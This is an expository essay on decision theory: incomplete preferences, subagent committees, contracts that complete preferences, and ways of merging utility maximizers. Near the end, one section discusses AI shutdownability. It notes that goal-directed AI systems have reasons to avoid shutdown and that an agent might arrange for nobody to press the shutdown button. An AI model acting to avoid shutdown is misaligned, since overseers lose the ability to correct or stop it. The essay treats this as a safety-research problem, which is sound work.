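Wentworth's agent can have a pizza with plain cheese, pepperoni, mushrooms, or both toppings. It prefers any topping to plain cheese, and both toppings to one. It won't swap pepperoni for mushrooms or mushrooms for pepperoni.

Nobody can run a money pump on this agent. It accepts a swap only if it likes the new pizza better, so no series of swaps can return it to the pizza it started with. A dealer could get it to trade cheese for mushroom and then mushroom for both toppings, but after that it would refuse every offer.

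The agent's preferences between pepperoni and mushroom are incomplete. This differs from indifference, because an indifferent agent would swap them back and forth for free. Wentworth interprets the incompleteness as a preference for keeping whichever one it has.

With only these four pizzas, a utility function nearly works. Cheese gets 0, pepperoni and mushroom get 1 each, and the pizza with both toppings gets 2, with the added rule that the agent keeps what it has when the numbers are equal. But suppose someone offers pepperoni with extra cheese. The agent prefers this to ordinary pepperoni but still won't give up a mushroom pizza for it. No utility function can represent these preferences, because the new pizza would need a higher number than pepperoni and the same number as mushroom, and those two numbers are equal.

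### From preferences to a committee

A committee of two can produce this behavior. One member cares only about pepperoni and the other only about mushrooms. The committee accepts a swap if it raises at least one member's score and lowers nobody's.

| Pizza | Pepperoni member | Mushroom member |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Pepperoni with extra cheese | 1.1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
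| Both toppings | 2 | 2 |

The same can be done for any preferences over finitely many options, as long as the preferences are transitive and never run in a circle. One way to build the committee is as follows:

1. List every complete ranking of the options that agrees with all the preferences the agent has.
2. Give each ranking to one member.
3. Accept a swap only if every member ranks the new option higher.

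If the agent prefers pepperoni to cheese, every ranking on the list puts pepperoni higher, so the vote is unanimous. If it has no preference between pepperoni and mushroom, some rankings put pepperoni higher and others mushroom, so some committee member always objects. A few rankings are usually enough to represent the agent's preferences, and mathematicians call the smallest sufficient number the order dimension. It is two for the pizzas, but it can be infinite if there are infinitely many options.

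Majority voting gave the three voters in an earlier example circular preferences. A unanimity rule can't do this, because a cycle would require every member's own preferences to be circular. The drawback is that a single member can block any change.

### Preferences that depend on the route

Wentworth interprets gaps this way mainly because many systems have preferences that depend on their past. In one example, a traveler prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. If the only states are cities, these preferences are circular. Wentworth therefore splits New York into two states, one for each route. The traveler can never swap one of these for the other, so there is no preference between them. Wentworth calls missing information such as the route "hidden state".

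Wentworth was most interested in the example of financial markets, where the hidden state is who owns what. Suppose Ann would give up to two apples for an orange, and Bob would give at most half an apple. A dealer offers the market one orange for one apple. The market accepts if Ann owns all the fruit and refuses if Bob does, even though it contains the same fruit in both cases. The traders will never all agree to move wealth from one to another, because somebody would lose, so the market has no preference between the two distributions.

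We should be as restrained in adding hidden state as in counting entire histories as outcomes, because if every route is a separate state, every agent passes the test. The market is a convincing case because anyone can check who owns the fruit. For the traveler, we would want to know what about Philadelphia makes Boston more attractive.

### Committees that face risk

Wentworth left out uncertainty and described it as a wide-open problem. Economists had already solved much of it. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, kept transitivity, independence and a slightly stronger form of continuity, but dropped completeness. When there are finitely many outcomes, their theorem says that an agent's preferences satisfy these conditions exactly when there is a set U of utility functions such that, for all prospects X and Y,

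X is at least as preferred as Y if and only if Σ p_X(o) · u(o) ≥ Σ p_Y(o) · u(o) for every u in U.

If U contains only one function, the result is the ordinary expected utility theorem. If it contains several, the agent acts like a committee of expected-utility maximizers who each have a veto. Von Neumann and Morgenstern conceded in 1944 that completeness was doubtful, and suggested that a theory without it would need utility with several dimensions.

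The delivery robot's parcel subagent scores delivering everything at 10, recharging at 0 and the mixed plan at 6. Its battery subagent scores them at 0, 10 and 7. Tossing a coin between delivering everything and recharging has an expected score of 5 for each subagent, so both prefer the mixed plan, and so does the robot. The robot has no preference between the mixed plan and delivering everything, because switching to the mixed plan would lower the parcel subagent's score and switching to delivering everything would lower the battery subagent's.

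Dubra and colleagues also show that for any such agent, there is a single utility function that agrees with all of its preferences. For the robot, the sum of the two scores is one such function. But the sum also ranks the mixed plan above delivering everything, by 13 to 10, although the robot has no preference between them. A single function can add preferences the agent lacks, and nobody could tell from the function alone which ones were added.

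Wentworth wanted to show that any agent nobody can exploit must act like such a committee. The theorem doesn't fully show this, because it assumes the independence axiom.

### The blocked route to pepperoni

In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell reversed the earlier conclusion. Another AI researcher, Nate Soares, had convinced Wentworth that a committee with vetoes passes up gains that all its members want. In the new example, John and David have to share one of five pizzas.

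| Utility for | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Suppose they have a mushroom pizza. One neighbor will swap an anchovy pizza for it, and another will swap a pepperoni pizza for the anchovy. John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so both would gain from the two swaps. But John vetoes the first swap, which would take him from 2 to 1, so they keep the mushroom pizza. David would veto the second, which would take him from 3 to 2.

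John and David solve the problem with a contract. John gives up his veto on switching from mushroom to anchovy, and David gives up his veto on switching from anchovy to pepperoni. The pair now has complete preferences, with sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

In Wentworth and Lorell's own version, John and David get three random offers, each of which applies to whatever pizza they have at the time. They can then go straight from mushroom to pepperoni if someone offers it, so the vetoes cost them something only on average. Whether the contract suits them both depends on which offers are common. Suppose that out of 100 evenings, they have mushroom and get a last offer of anchovy on 20, and have anchovy and get a last offer of pepperoni on 60. (The vetoes make no difference on the other 20.)

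| Arrangement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's total | John's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 20 | 60 | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| Both give them up | 0 | 20 | 60 | 180 | 200 |
| John gives his up, David has a one-in-three chance of losing his | 0 | 60 | 20 | 220 | 120 |

David would refuse the simple contract, because he would lose 20. Wentworth and Lorell therefore add a lottery. As soon as both members sign, they draw a random number that permanently decides whether David loses his veto. If the chance that he loses it is one in three, the expected number of anchovy evenings stays at 60, and on average 20 mushroom evenings become pepperoni evenings. Both members expect to gain 20.

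The same method works whenever an agent prefers one option to another and has no preference between either of them and some third option. Wentworth and Lorell call such preferences strongly incomplete. The lottery moves some probability from the worse option to the better one and leaves the probability of the third unchanged. If there is no such trio of options, a utility function represents the preferences, with equal numbers wherever there is a gap. (The original agent with four pizzas was in this position until someone offered it extra cheese.)

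Wentworth and Lorell conclude that utility-maximizing subagents have an incentive to sign contracts until together they act like a single utility maximizer. They also challenge the view of most economists that real markets don't behave this way, arguing that if it is true, somebody could get rich by arranging the missing contracts for a share of the gains.

Even if the argument works, it gives the committee a utility function only for definite outcomes such as pizzas. One reader of the post noted that an expected-utility maximizer must also satisfy other axioms, including independence.

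### Are the vetoes to blame, or the preferences?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied that Wentworth and Lorell had considered only one way to act on incomplete preferences, a short-sighted veto. An agent with no preference between two options could take either instead of always keeping the one it has. Thornley proposes the Caprice Rule, under which the agent rejects any series of trades if another available series is at least as good by every one of its utility functions and better by at least one, then chooses freely from the rest.

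Suppose a single agent has both David's and John's utility functions and knows about the two neighbors. It can stay with mushroom, stop at anchovy, or go on to pepperoni. Pepperoni is better than mushroom by both functions, so the agent rules out staying with mushroom and picks either of the others. It no longer misses the gain, but it still has no preference between anchovy and pepperoni, so its preferences remain incomplete.

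Unlike Wentworth's committee, an agent that swaps freely could trade pepperoni for anchovy and then anchovy for mushroom, and end up worse off by both functions. Thornley's rule also prevents this, because it implies that the agent never settles for something worse than an option it has already turned down. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), this policy avoids Gustafsson's money pump for completeness, and decision theorists who don't require completeness ask only that one could fill the gaps in an agent's preferences without creating a contradiction.

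Gustafsson would object that a rational choice depends only on the options still open, whereas this agent has to remember the pepperoni it gave up. But the agent doesn't prefer mushroom to anchovy, so it can follow the policy and refuse the mushroom without acting against any preference. Alex could have protected himself by resolving to refuse every swap, but he would then have had to refuse swaps he wanted. It seems reasonable for the pizza agent to use its memory to choose between options it doesn't rank.

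Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, turned this reply into a set of theorems. Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. Under Petersen's rule, the agent finds the plans that are acceptable to it now and picks any that was not worse than another such plan at an earlier point. This makes an agent with incomplete preferences invulnerable whether it makes a new plan at every step, reasons backward from the last step, or makes one plan and sticks to it. The result also holds when chance affects what happens. (For agents that make a new plan at every step, the chances must not depend on what the agent intends to do later.)

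A remaining worry is that an agent following such a rule might gradually fill in its preferences until it acts like a utility maximizer. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule sets off toward the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have set off toward the water.

Unexpected offers are harder to deal with. Suppose the agent swaps pepperoni for anchovy, expecting no more offers, and someone then offers mushroom. The rule makes it refuse, so it acts as though it preferred anchovy to mushroom. Petersen proved that this effect is limited if the options fall into separate classes, where the agent can compare any two options in the same class but none in different classes. The agent then always remains free to choose among the best options of the different classes. This result doesn't cover David and John's pizzas, which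 can't be divided into such classes because mushroom and anchovy are both comparable with cheese but not with each other.

### Foresight, beliefs and contracts

Thornley adds that an agent that knows which trades are coming can follow his rule and lose nothing. If it doesn't know, it may miss a gain, but it won't find out, so it has no reason to change its preferences. He compares missing the gain to failing to buy a lottery ticket that would have won.

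On this view, the pressure to complete the preferences has to come from someone who looks further ahead than the agent does. Wentworth and Lorell partly agree. They concede that it is odd for John and David to look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. They suggest that a designer, evolution or a training process might complete the preferences beforehand.

Even a far-sighted designer can't always help a short-sighted agent avoid mistakes. Suppose the agent must choose between mushroom and anchovy. On half the evenings, choosing anchovy would lead to an offer of pepperoni, so mushroom is a mistake. On the other half, choosing mushroom would lead to an offer of an even better anchovy pizza, so anchovy is a mistake. If the agent chooses mushroom with probability p, its chance of a mistake is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is one half whatever p is. The designer can reduce this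 chance only if one kind of evening is more common than the other.

Wentworth objects that an agent can't realistically know all the coming trades. It can care about the future and plan for it without knowing whether anyone will offer pepperoni later. Thornley answers that the agent can treat the first swap as a gamble. Let q be the chance that an offer of pepperoni follows the anchovy, and suppose the pair would accept it. Taking the anchovy is then worth 3q + 1(1 − q), or 1 + 2q, to John, who gets 2 from mushroom. To David it is worth 3 − q, which is always more than the 1 he gets from mushroom. So if q is above one half, both want to take the anchovy. If q is below one half, John would rather keep the mushroom, so the pair doesn't pass up a swap that both want.

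But the pair wouldn't accept the pepperoni, because once they have the anchovy pizza, David has his 3 and would veto the change. John can predict this, so he vetoes the anchovy, however likely the second offer is. Foresight alone doesn't help two people who each have their own interests, just as it didn't help X and Y save their coins.

The two sides are therefore partly talking about different things. Petersen points out that a group of subagents is not the same as a single agent with incomplete preferences. The single agent can follow Thornley's rule without giving anything up, and it doesn't need contracts. A committee whose members want different things needs some way to hold David to his promise, and then Wentworth and Lorell's argument applies.

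How far it applies depends on the contracts:

- John and David need similar beliefs about which offers are coming. If they disagree, there may be no lottery that appeals to both, although bets or insurance between them might do instead.
- The relevant swaps have to be possible. One reader imagined that David and John each care most about their own life. No contract can first let John die to save David and later reverse the exchange. Wentworth and Lorell's argument doesn't cover swaps that have no chance of happening.
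- Negotiating must not cost more than it gains. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that buyers and sellers who keep their valuations private can't always make every trade that would benefit both.

Another reader doubted whether a lottery secures every sure gain. Suppose offers of anchovy for mushroom are a third as common as offers of pepperoni for anchovy, so that David again has a one-in-three chance of losing his veto. If the two offers come in turn, the pair could be sure of getting pepperoni by accepting both. But two times out of three David still has his veto and blocks the second trade, leaving them with anchovy, which John likes less than the mushroom he started with.

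To show that the members could do better on average, Wentworth and Lorell need only some contract that improves on the vetoes, not the best possible one. The members would have to bargain over which contract to choose, and Wentworth and Lorell accept that the bargaining could break down.

### Is there really a committee inside?

The committee argument doesn't by itself give a theoretical basis for the idea that people have many competing subagents, though Wentworth suggested in 2019 that it does. The argument starts from an agent's preferences and constructs a committee that would produce them. A single program with a list of acceptable swaps would produce exactly the same behavior, so being able to describe an agent as a committee doesn't show that it contains separate subagents.

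Behavior doesn't even determine how many members the committee has. Two members are enough to represent an agent that prefers pepperoni to mushroom but can't compare either of them with a salad. The representation Petersen uses has five, one for each way of filling in the gaps, including ties. The theorem of Dubra and colleagues doesn't fix the number either. If two members both approve of a change, a third whose utility is the average of theirs would approve of it too, so adding the third doesn't affect what the committee decides.

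Researchers have to look inside the agent or interfere with it to find out whether the members exist. Wentworth imagines that an AI could one day use a scan of all the connections in a human brain to work out whether the brain contains one optimizer or several that negotiate. Wentworth would bet on several. A simpler test would be to disable one part. If an agent has separate pepperoni and mushroom members, an agent whose mushroom member is damaged should gladly swap mushroom for pepperoni and otherwise behave normally.

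A unanimous committee also describes people's behavior poorly. Many people switch from the larger, later reward to the smaller one, which a patient subagent with a veto would prevent. When a reader of *Why Subagents?* suggested that majorities might be more realistic, another replied that only some subagents need the power to block a particular decision. That sounds more like how people behave, but the theorem no longer applies. If the power to block passes from one subagent to another, the agent can go in circles, as X and Y did.

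### Agents that accept being shut down

Thornley's interest in incomplete preferences comes from a problem in AI safety. An AI system with a goal usually has a reason to avoid being shut down, since it can achieve more while running. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events in which they run for the same length of time. Such an agent would rather earn 10 than 5 before a shutdown at noon, but it would have no preference between earning 10 by noon and earning 20 by midnight. Indifference between those two wouldn't be enough, because a slightly larger reward by midnight would then give the agent a reason to delay the shutdown.

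Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent maximizes expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. It would therefore have no reason to use any resources to hasten or delay its shutdown.

If agents tend to complete their preferences, a shutdown proposal that relies on incomplete preferences could fail, because the agent might acquire a preference about when to shut down. Wentworth and Lorell drew that conclusion themselves. The danger seems smaller for a single agent that follows a rule like Thornley's or Petersen's than for a real committee. But training is the kind of outside influence that could complete the agent's preferences, and Thornley acknowledges that it might be an obstacle.

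Wentworth also worries that an agent following Petersen's rule might begin with a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown button and then make sure that nobody does. Petersen replied that other parts of Thornley's proposal should prevent this, but had not yet worked out formally how they combine with the rule.

The gaps may also waste opportunities. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) raises this objection to simulated agents that Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained to collect coins on a small grid. The agents learned to collect nearly as many coins as possible in a game of any given length, and to choose almost at random between lengths. In one example, the game lasts two moves, but pressing a button adds three more. An ordinary agent presses the button to collect more coins, while a perfectly neutral one presses it half the time, however many coins the longer game offers.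 The neutral agent loses nothing by its own preferences, since it doesn't rank the longer game above the shorter one, but the people who wanted the coins get fewer on average.

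## Merging two expected-utility maximizers into one agent

John and David's contracts gave the pair a single ranking of five pizzas, but left open how the pair should choose between gambles. Suppose two subagents, each an expected-utility maximizer, want to merge into one agent that acts for both and obeys all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, proved a theorem that leaves them very little choice about its preferences. Harsanyi was writing about societies, but the theorem applies to any group that meets its assumptions:

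- Each member's preferences between prospects obey the four axioms.
- The merged agent's preferences obey them too.
- If every member finds one prospect at least as good as another, so does the merged agent. If one of them also prefers it, the merged agent prefers it.

The members must also agree on the probabilities. The merged agent's utility function is then a weighted sum,

U = w_A · u_A + w_B · u_B,

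where both weights are positive.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, use an example with fruit to derive this. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, so each gives a banana a utility of 1 and a coconut a utility of 0. Suppose Ann gives an apple 0.6, meaning that she is indifferent between an apple and a gamble with a 60 percent chance of a banana and a 40 percent chance of a coconut. Bob gives a strawberry 0.5. The merged agent assigns 1 to the outcome where both get bananas and 0 to the outcome where both get coconuts. Let x be the utility it assigns to the outcome where Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a strawberry.

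1. Compare two coin tosses. In one, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob the strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In the other, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob the strawberry. Each of them has an even chance of their fruit either way, so both are indifferent, and the merged agent must be too.
2. The merged agent values each toss at the average of its two results. So x must equal the value of "apple for Ann, coconut for Bob" plus the value of "coconut for Ann, strawberry for Bob".
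3. With a coconut for Bob either way, the merged agent must follow Ann, who treats the apple as a 60 percent chance of a banana. "Apple for Ann, coconut for Bob" is therefore worth 0.6 · w_A, where w_A is the value of a banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob. By the same reasoning, "coconut for Ann, strawberry for Bob" is worth 0.5 · w_B.

That makes x equal to 0.6 · w_A + 0.5 · w_B. The first step prevents the merged agent from caring whether Ann and Bob are lucky together or at each other's expense. Some philosophers who want a group to care about equal results therefore accept the third assumption for definite outcomes but reject it for gambles.

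The theorem shows that a weighted sum, like the delivery robot's, is the only kind of arbiter that meets all the assumptions. A committee with vetoes violates them because its preferences are incomplete, and W-learning can violate them by having circular preferences. The theorem doesn't supply the weights, so the members have to bargain over them.

### Who gets the cake?

Richard Ngo uses a simple example to show how restrictive this is. Alice and Bob each value cake linearly, so twice as much cake is exactly twice as good. If Alice's weight is w and Bob's is 1 − w, giving Alice a share x of a cake is worth

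w · x + (1 − w) · (1 − x) = (1 − w) + (2w − 1) · x

to the merged agent. If w is above one half, this rises with x, so Alice gets the whole cake, and every later cake too. If w is below one half, Bob gets them all. At exactly one half, x drops out and the agent doesn't care who gets the cake.

Bob would never agree to the first arrangement, and Alice would never agree to the second. The third treats them equally but is fragile, since the agent would give all of Alice's cake to Bob to save a penny.

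Tossing a coin for the cake and taking turns each week both seem fair, since Alice and Bob can each expect half the cake, but the merged agent never prefers either to giving every cake to the person with the larger weight. The expected utility of a coin toss is the average of the utilities of its two results, and an average never exceeds the larger of two numbers. With weights of 0.6 for Alice and 0.4 for Bob, a cake for Alice is worth 0.6, a cake for Bob 0.4 and the toss 0.5. Ten weeks of taking turns are worth 5 to the merged agent whatever the weights are, while giving all ten cakes to the person with the larger weight is worth ten times that weight, which is at least 5.

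The problem largely disappears if each extra bite of cake is worth less to Alice and Bob than the last. Say half a cake is worth 20 to each of them and a whole cake 30. With equal weights, splitting the cake is worth 20 and giving it all to one of them is worth 15, so the agent splits it. It does so for any weight between one third and two thirds. If eating cake one week makes them value it less the next, the agent will also alternate whole cakes between them. A single utility function can therefore produce turn-taking when the members value cake less after having some. The agent has no such reason to share when they value cake linearly, or when there is a single indivisible good.

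### Is it irrational to want a coin toss?

The economist Peter Diamond made this objection to Harsanyi in 1967. Segal illustrates it in *Randomization and fairness axioms and objections* with one kidney and two patients. The patient who gets the kidney has a utility of 1 and the other has 0, so the sum is 1 whoever gets it. If a hospital tosses a coin, each patient's expected utility is 0.5, and the sum is still 1. By Harsanyi's theorem, the toss is no better than picking a patient directly, which seems strange.

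If the hospital is indifferent between the two patients, preferring a coin toss to giving either one the kidney outright violates the independence axiom. The toss takes a certain kidney for the second patient and replaces half of that probability with a half chance that the first patient gets it. Since the hospital considers those two outcomes equally good, independence implies that the toss is exactly as good as the certain kidney.

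If the patients care only about getting the kidney, both are indifferent between "a kidney after a fair toss" and "a kidney without one". By Harsanyi's third assumption the hospital must be indifferent too, so it can't keep the axiom by treating the first outcome as better. The extra value would belong to the hospital but to neither patient, like the taste for alternation one could attribute to the agent with the twenty coins. If the patients also care about having a fair chance, their utility functions already include it, and the sum can favor the toss.

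The AI researcher Scott Garrabrant gives up independence instead. In what he calls geometric rationality, an agent multiplies its members' expected utilities. With equal weights, it maximizes

E[u_A] · E[u_B].

Giving the whole cake to Alice or to Bob scores 1 × 0 = 0, and a toss scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so this agent prefers the toss (or an even split, which scores the same). Using the product doesn't require a common unit, since doubling all of Bob's utilities doubles every score and leaves the ranking unchanged. But it does require a zero point for each member. If we add 1 to all of Bob's utilities, a whole cake for Alice scores 1 and the toss only 0.75, which reverses their ranking. The mathematician John Nash used the same product in a theory of bargaining, where zero is what each side gets if the talks fail.

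Garrabrant's main example is a married couple. Bob wants to live in Boston and Alice in Atlanta, and there is an 80 percent chance that Bob will get a wonderful job in California. The 80 percent figure is invented to fit the story.

| Plan | Bob | Alice | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Boston | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| California | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 8.2 | 2.2 | 18.04 |
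| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 8.8 | 2 | 17.6 |

If there were no job in California, the couple would choose Boston. When the job is a possibility, they make Atlanta their second choice, because Bob already has so much to look forward to. Mixing the same chance of California into both options reverses their preference.

It seems a dealer could exploit this. The couple agree on Atlanta as their second choice, the job falls through, and the dealer offers to switch them to Boston for a small fee. If they decided afresh, they would pay. Garrabrant answers that they stick to the plan, because Atlanta was Alice's share of a bargain that gave Bob an 80 percent chance of California. So they reject Gustafsson's premise that a rational choice depends only on the options still open.

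One reader objected that Alice and Bob would both do better with insurance, under which they move to Boston and Bob compensates Alice. Garrabrant had assumed that no adequate compensation was possible for such a big decision.

An expected-utility maximizer could also carry out the couple's plan. If Alice's utility counts 3.7 times as much as Bob's, the weighted sum is about 17.4 for California, 12.1 for Atlanta and 11.4 for Boston. An agent with those weights would go to California if it could and otherwise to Atlanta, and it would refuse the dealer's offer without having to remember any bargain. With suitable weights, an agent could carry out any plan that maximizes the product, as long as it can also choose randomly between plans. Garrabrant's rule departs from expected utility only because it sets different weights for different situations, whereas Harsanyi's merged agent must always keep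 the same weights. If the members can settle the weights once they know which situation they face, they may not need to give up the axiom.

### When the members disagree about the facts

Agreement on the probabilities is a demanding assumption. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) considers what happens without it, using the example of a robot that Alice and Bob share and that will divide a cake between them. Each values half the cake at 20 and all of it at 30. Neither cares about the cake's color, but Alice is 90 percent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 percent sure it will be green. If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this plan.

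A robot with fixed weights can't follow it. If Alice's weight is above two thirds, she gets the cake whatever its color. If her weight is below one third, Bob gets the cake, and in between the robot splits it. Even at the boundaries, where the robot is indifferent between splitting the cake and giving it all to one person, the other person can't expect more than 20.

Critch and Russell proved that an arrangement is Pareto-optimal, meaning that nobody can improve it for one member without making it worse for another, only if the agent always takes the action a that maximizes

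w_A · P_A(o) · E_A[u_A | o, a] + w_B · P_B(o) · E_B[u_B | o, a]

for some starting weights. Here o is everything the agent has observed so far, and P_A(o) is the probability that Alice's original beliefs gave to those observations. E_A is Alice's expected utility by her own beliefs, updated on what the agent has seen. The agent therefore uses each member's beliefs to judge what is good for that member, and gives more weight to whoever predicted better.

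Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and Alice thinks the chance of rain is 0.8 while Bob thinks it is 0.2. If it rains, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, a ratio of 4 to 1. If it stays dry, the ratio is 1 to 4. If both repeat their forecasts the next day regardless of the first day's weather, the ratio after two wet days is 16 to 1, and after a wet day and then a dry one it is 1 to 1.

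These weights can decide who is in control. After one rainy day, with weights of 0.8 for Alice and 0.2 for Bob, the whole cake for Alice is worth 24, a split 20 and the whole cake for Bob 6, so the agent does what Alice wants. After one dry day, it does what Bob wants. This change of control is part of an optimal plan, though an observer might think the agent was as badly organized as the one with the twenty coins. X and Y could both have done better by switching less often, whereas Alice and Bob have no alternative that both would have preferred at the start. Each expected 0.8 × 30 = 24 from this plan and would have got 20 from an even split.

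The proof also shows that this agent still maximizes expected utility in one sense. Because it can choose randomly between plans at the start, every Pareto-optimal plan maximizes some weighted sum of Alice's expected utility, calculated with her beliefs, and Bob's, calculated with his. A single agent would calculate the same sum if it believed that a hidden coin flip had put it either in a world that works as Alice thinks, where only her utility counts, or in one that works as Bob thinks, where only his does. Rain is evidence for Alice's world, so Bayes' rule raises its probability from 0.5 to 0.8. If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, no observation can favor either of them, so the weights stay fixed and the result is Harsanyi's formula.

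The bet on the cake's color is less clearly a good idea. Whatever the color, splitting the cake produces a total utility of 40 and the bet produces 30. An agent that weights Alice's and Bob's utilities equally would therefore prefer splitting, whatever probability it assigned to a red cake. Alice and Bob agree to the bet only because each expects the other to lose.

According to Mongin and Pivato (2018), a group can respect its members' unanimous preferences either before or after the uncertainty is resolved. The second approach respects their agreement about final outcomes and adds the group's own principle for decisions under uncertainty. The two approaches are compatible only when the probabilities are given. If the merger needs the members' consent, they will probably insist on the first approach, since they must consent before they know the facts. Someone designing an agent for other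 people's benefit has a better reason to choose the second.

Critch and Russell also assume that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree. In practice, Alice might take Bob's confidence as evidence and become less sure of herself, which would make the bet less attractive. The loser also has to accept the result. Critch mainly wanted to make shared AI systems attractive enough that rival nations would build one together instead of racing, but a nation that had just lost most of its weight in such a system might well want to leave.

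### Members who lie or break their promises

Ngo thinks problems like this count against the weighted sum itself. In 2025 he proposed a theory of "coalitional agency", in which agents consist of subagents that compete and cooperate, and these consist of smaller subagents. He intends the theory to cover people, companies and countries.

In Ngo's view, subagents that can't trust each other shouldn't merge into one expected-utility maximizer. The merged agent has to learn its members' utilities, and if it asks them, they can lie. The delivery robot, for example, chose the mixed plan because it had the highest average score, 6.5. If the parcel subagent claims that delivering everything is worth 20 to it instead of 10, the average for delivering everything rises to 10, and the robot chooses that plan instead. Members also have to keep their promises, but if Alice and Bob toss a coin for control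 of all future cakes, the loser gets nothing from keeping the deal.

The members should therefore look for an incentive-compatible procedure, meaning one that each of them does best by following honestly. The best-known example is "I cut, you choose". Alice cuts the cake and Bob takes the piece he prefers, so Alice protects herself by cutting pieces she values equally. Neither has to trust what the other says about their preferences. Ngo also suggests other procedures, several of which are ways of taking turns: giving each subagent its own kind of decision to make, choosing at random who decides, voting between two options, or letting one subagent choose another to take over.

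A procedure also covers situations that nobody foresaw. In Critch and Russell's account, the members agree in advance on what the agent will do after every possible series of observations, which is far too much for any real negotiation. In Ngo's account, they bargain only over how to make decisions.

Ngo roughly outlines a design with a prediction market for beliefs, auctions for plans and a vote for values. In the vote, which follows a proposal by Toby Newberry and Toby Ord, each option wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes. Suppose the delivery robot's two subagents have one vote each. If each votes for its own favorite plan, each has a 50% chance of getting a utility of 10, so its expected utility is 5. If both vote for the mixed plan instead, they get 6 and 7, so they have a reason to compromise. The weakness is that a subagent can start from an extreme position to win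 larger concessions.

A procedure still works only if members keep to it, and a single agent has no internal court to enforce it. Ngo's earlier essay *Coalitional agency* considers an agent whose goals bargain with one another as it learns. Early versions of the agent lock in commitments that a later, better-informed version may find foolish and damaging. Ngo hopes the later version would keep them anyway, because if it breaks its predecessors' promises, it can hardly expect its successors to keep its own. Ainslie's personal rules rest on much the same reasoning, and they fail whenever a person finds a good enough excuse. Ngo leaves open whether a stable arrangement of this kind exists.

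### Does a good merger still produce a maximizer?

Several readers thought that Ngo had given up on the weighted sum too early. One argued that two agents free to merge on any terms would choose Pareto-optimal ones, since otherwise both could do better, and that merging on such terms always produces an expected-utility maximizer. Sometimes the agents need to toss a coin first. In an example from the discussion of Garrabrant's essay, one AI system gets a utility of 1 if at least 60 percent of the universe becomes paperclips, and another gets 1 if at least 60 percent becomes staples. An agent maximizing the equally weighted sum would pursue whichever goal was even slightly more likely to succeed, so the system with the other goal would refuse to merge. But both could agree to toss a coin they trust and then build a maximizer of the winner's utility.

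Ngo answers with the example of a marriage. If each partner makes some of the decisions, they will sometimes work against each other, which isn't Pareto-optimal. They could avoid this by making one partner a dictator who takes the other's wishes into account, but the other would have no guarantee that the dictator would keep doing so. Partners therefore each keep some power and accept the inefficiency, and Ngo thinks democratic countries do the same.

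Another reader replied that AI systems might not need trust, because they could jointly supervise the construction of their successor and check its program. Ngo thinks this works only if the program contains a utility function that others can read, and a neural network doesn't contain one. Even then, a system could change itself before the negotiations to improve its bargaining position. If it really became furious whenever it got no cake, its demand for more cake would be honest. The reader suggested basing the merger on what each system originally wanted, as shown by records of its training.

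The tie over the cake may also be less of a problem than it seems. One reader pointed out that providing cake will rarely be equally easy for both members, and when it isn't, an agent that weights them equally would give the cake to whoever costs less to serve. Suppose the agent has a budget of 12, cakes cost 2 each for one member and 3 each for the other, and each member is equally likely to be the cheaper one. If the agent spends everything on the cheaper member, it buys 6 cakes, so each member can expect 3 on average. If it splits the budget equally, it buys 3 cakes for one and 2 for the other, so each can expect 2.5. Both members should therefore prefer the first policy, even though each risks getting nothing.

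Ngo accepts the arithmetic but thinks the deal fails under slightly less ideal conditions. Members have a reason to misstate their costs while they bargain, and any member who turns out to be expensive has a reason to leave. A friend of Alice's could also sell the agent cheap cakes on condition that Alice eats them, which would divert Bob's share of the budget to her.

Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir, a doctoral student in computer science, objects that Ngo confuses the result of a merger with the mechanism for achieving it. Nobody proposes to maximize a weighted sum of utilities by simply asking people for theirs. A market can maximize it without asking if there is perfect competition, everyone has the same information and there are no trading costs. Sudhir also considers incentive compatibility too weak to define an agent. Any procedure can be made incentive-compatible by building the members'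 strategies into it, so that they report honestly and the procedure carries out their strategies for them. He thinks a coalition is less of a single agent the more its members lose to frictions such as unequal information and trading costs.

Sudhir seems right that the weighted sum can remain the standard even when nobody can reach it by asking the members what they want. But Myerson and Satterthwaite's result about buyers and sellers with private valuations shows that sometimes no mechanism can reach it. Ngo's theory is about the best the members can do in those cases, a question Harsanyi's theorem doesn't address.

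Other critics doubt that coalitions are as fundamental as Ngo believes. They point to basic chess programs, which search through moves and score the resulting positions by a fixed formula, without any subagents. They also object that if every agent consisted of smaller agents, the division would never end. Ngo replies that it stops at subagents with a very narrow task, such as picking up a cup within the next second, and that at this level planning and habit differ little.

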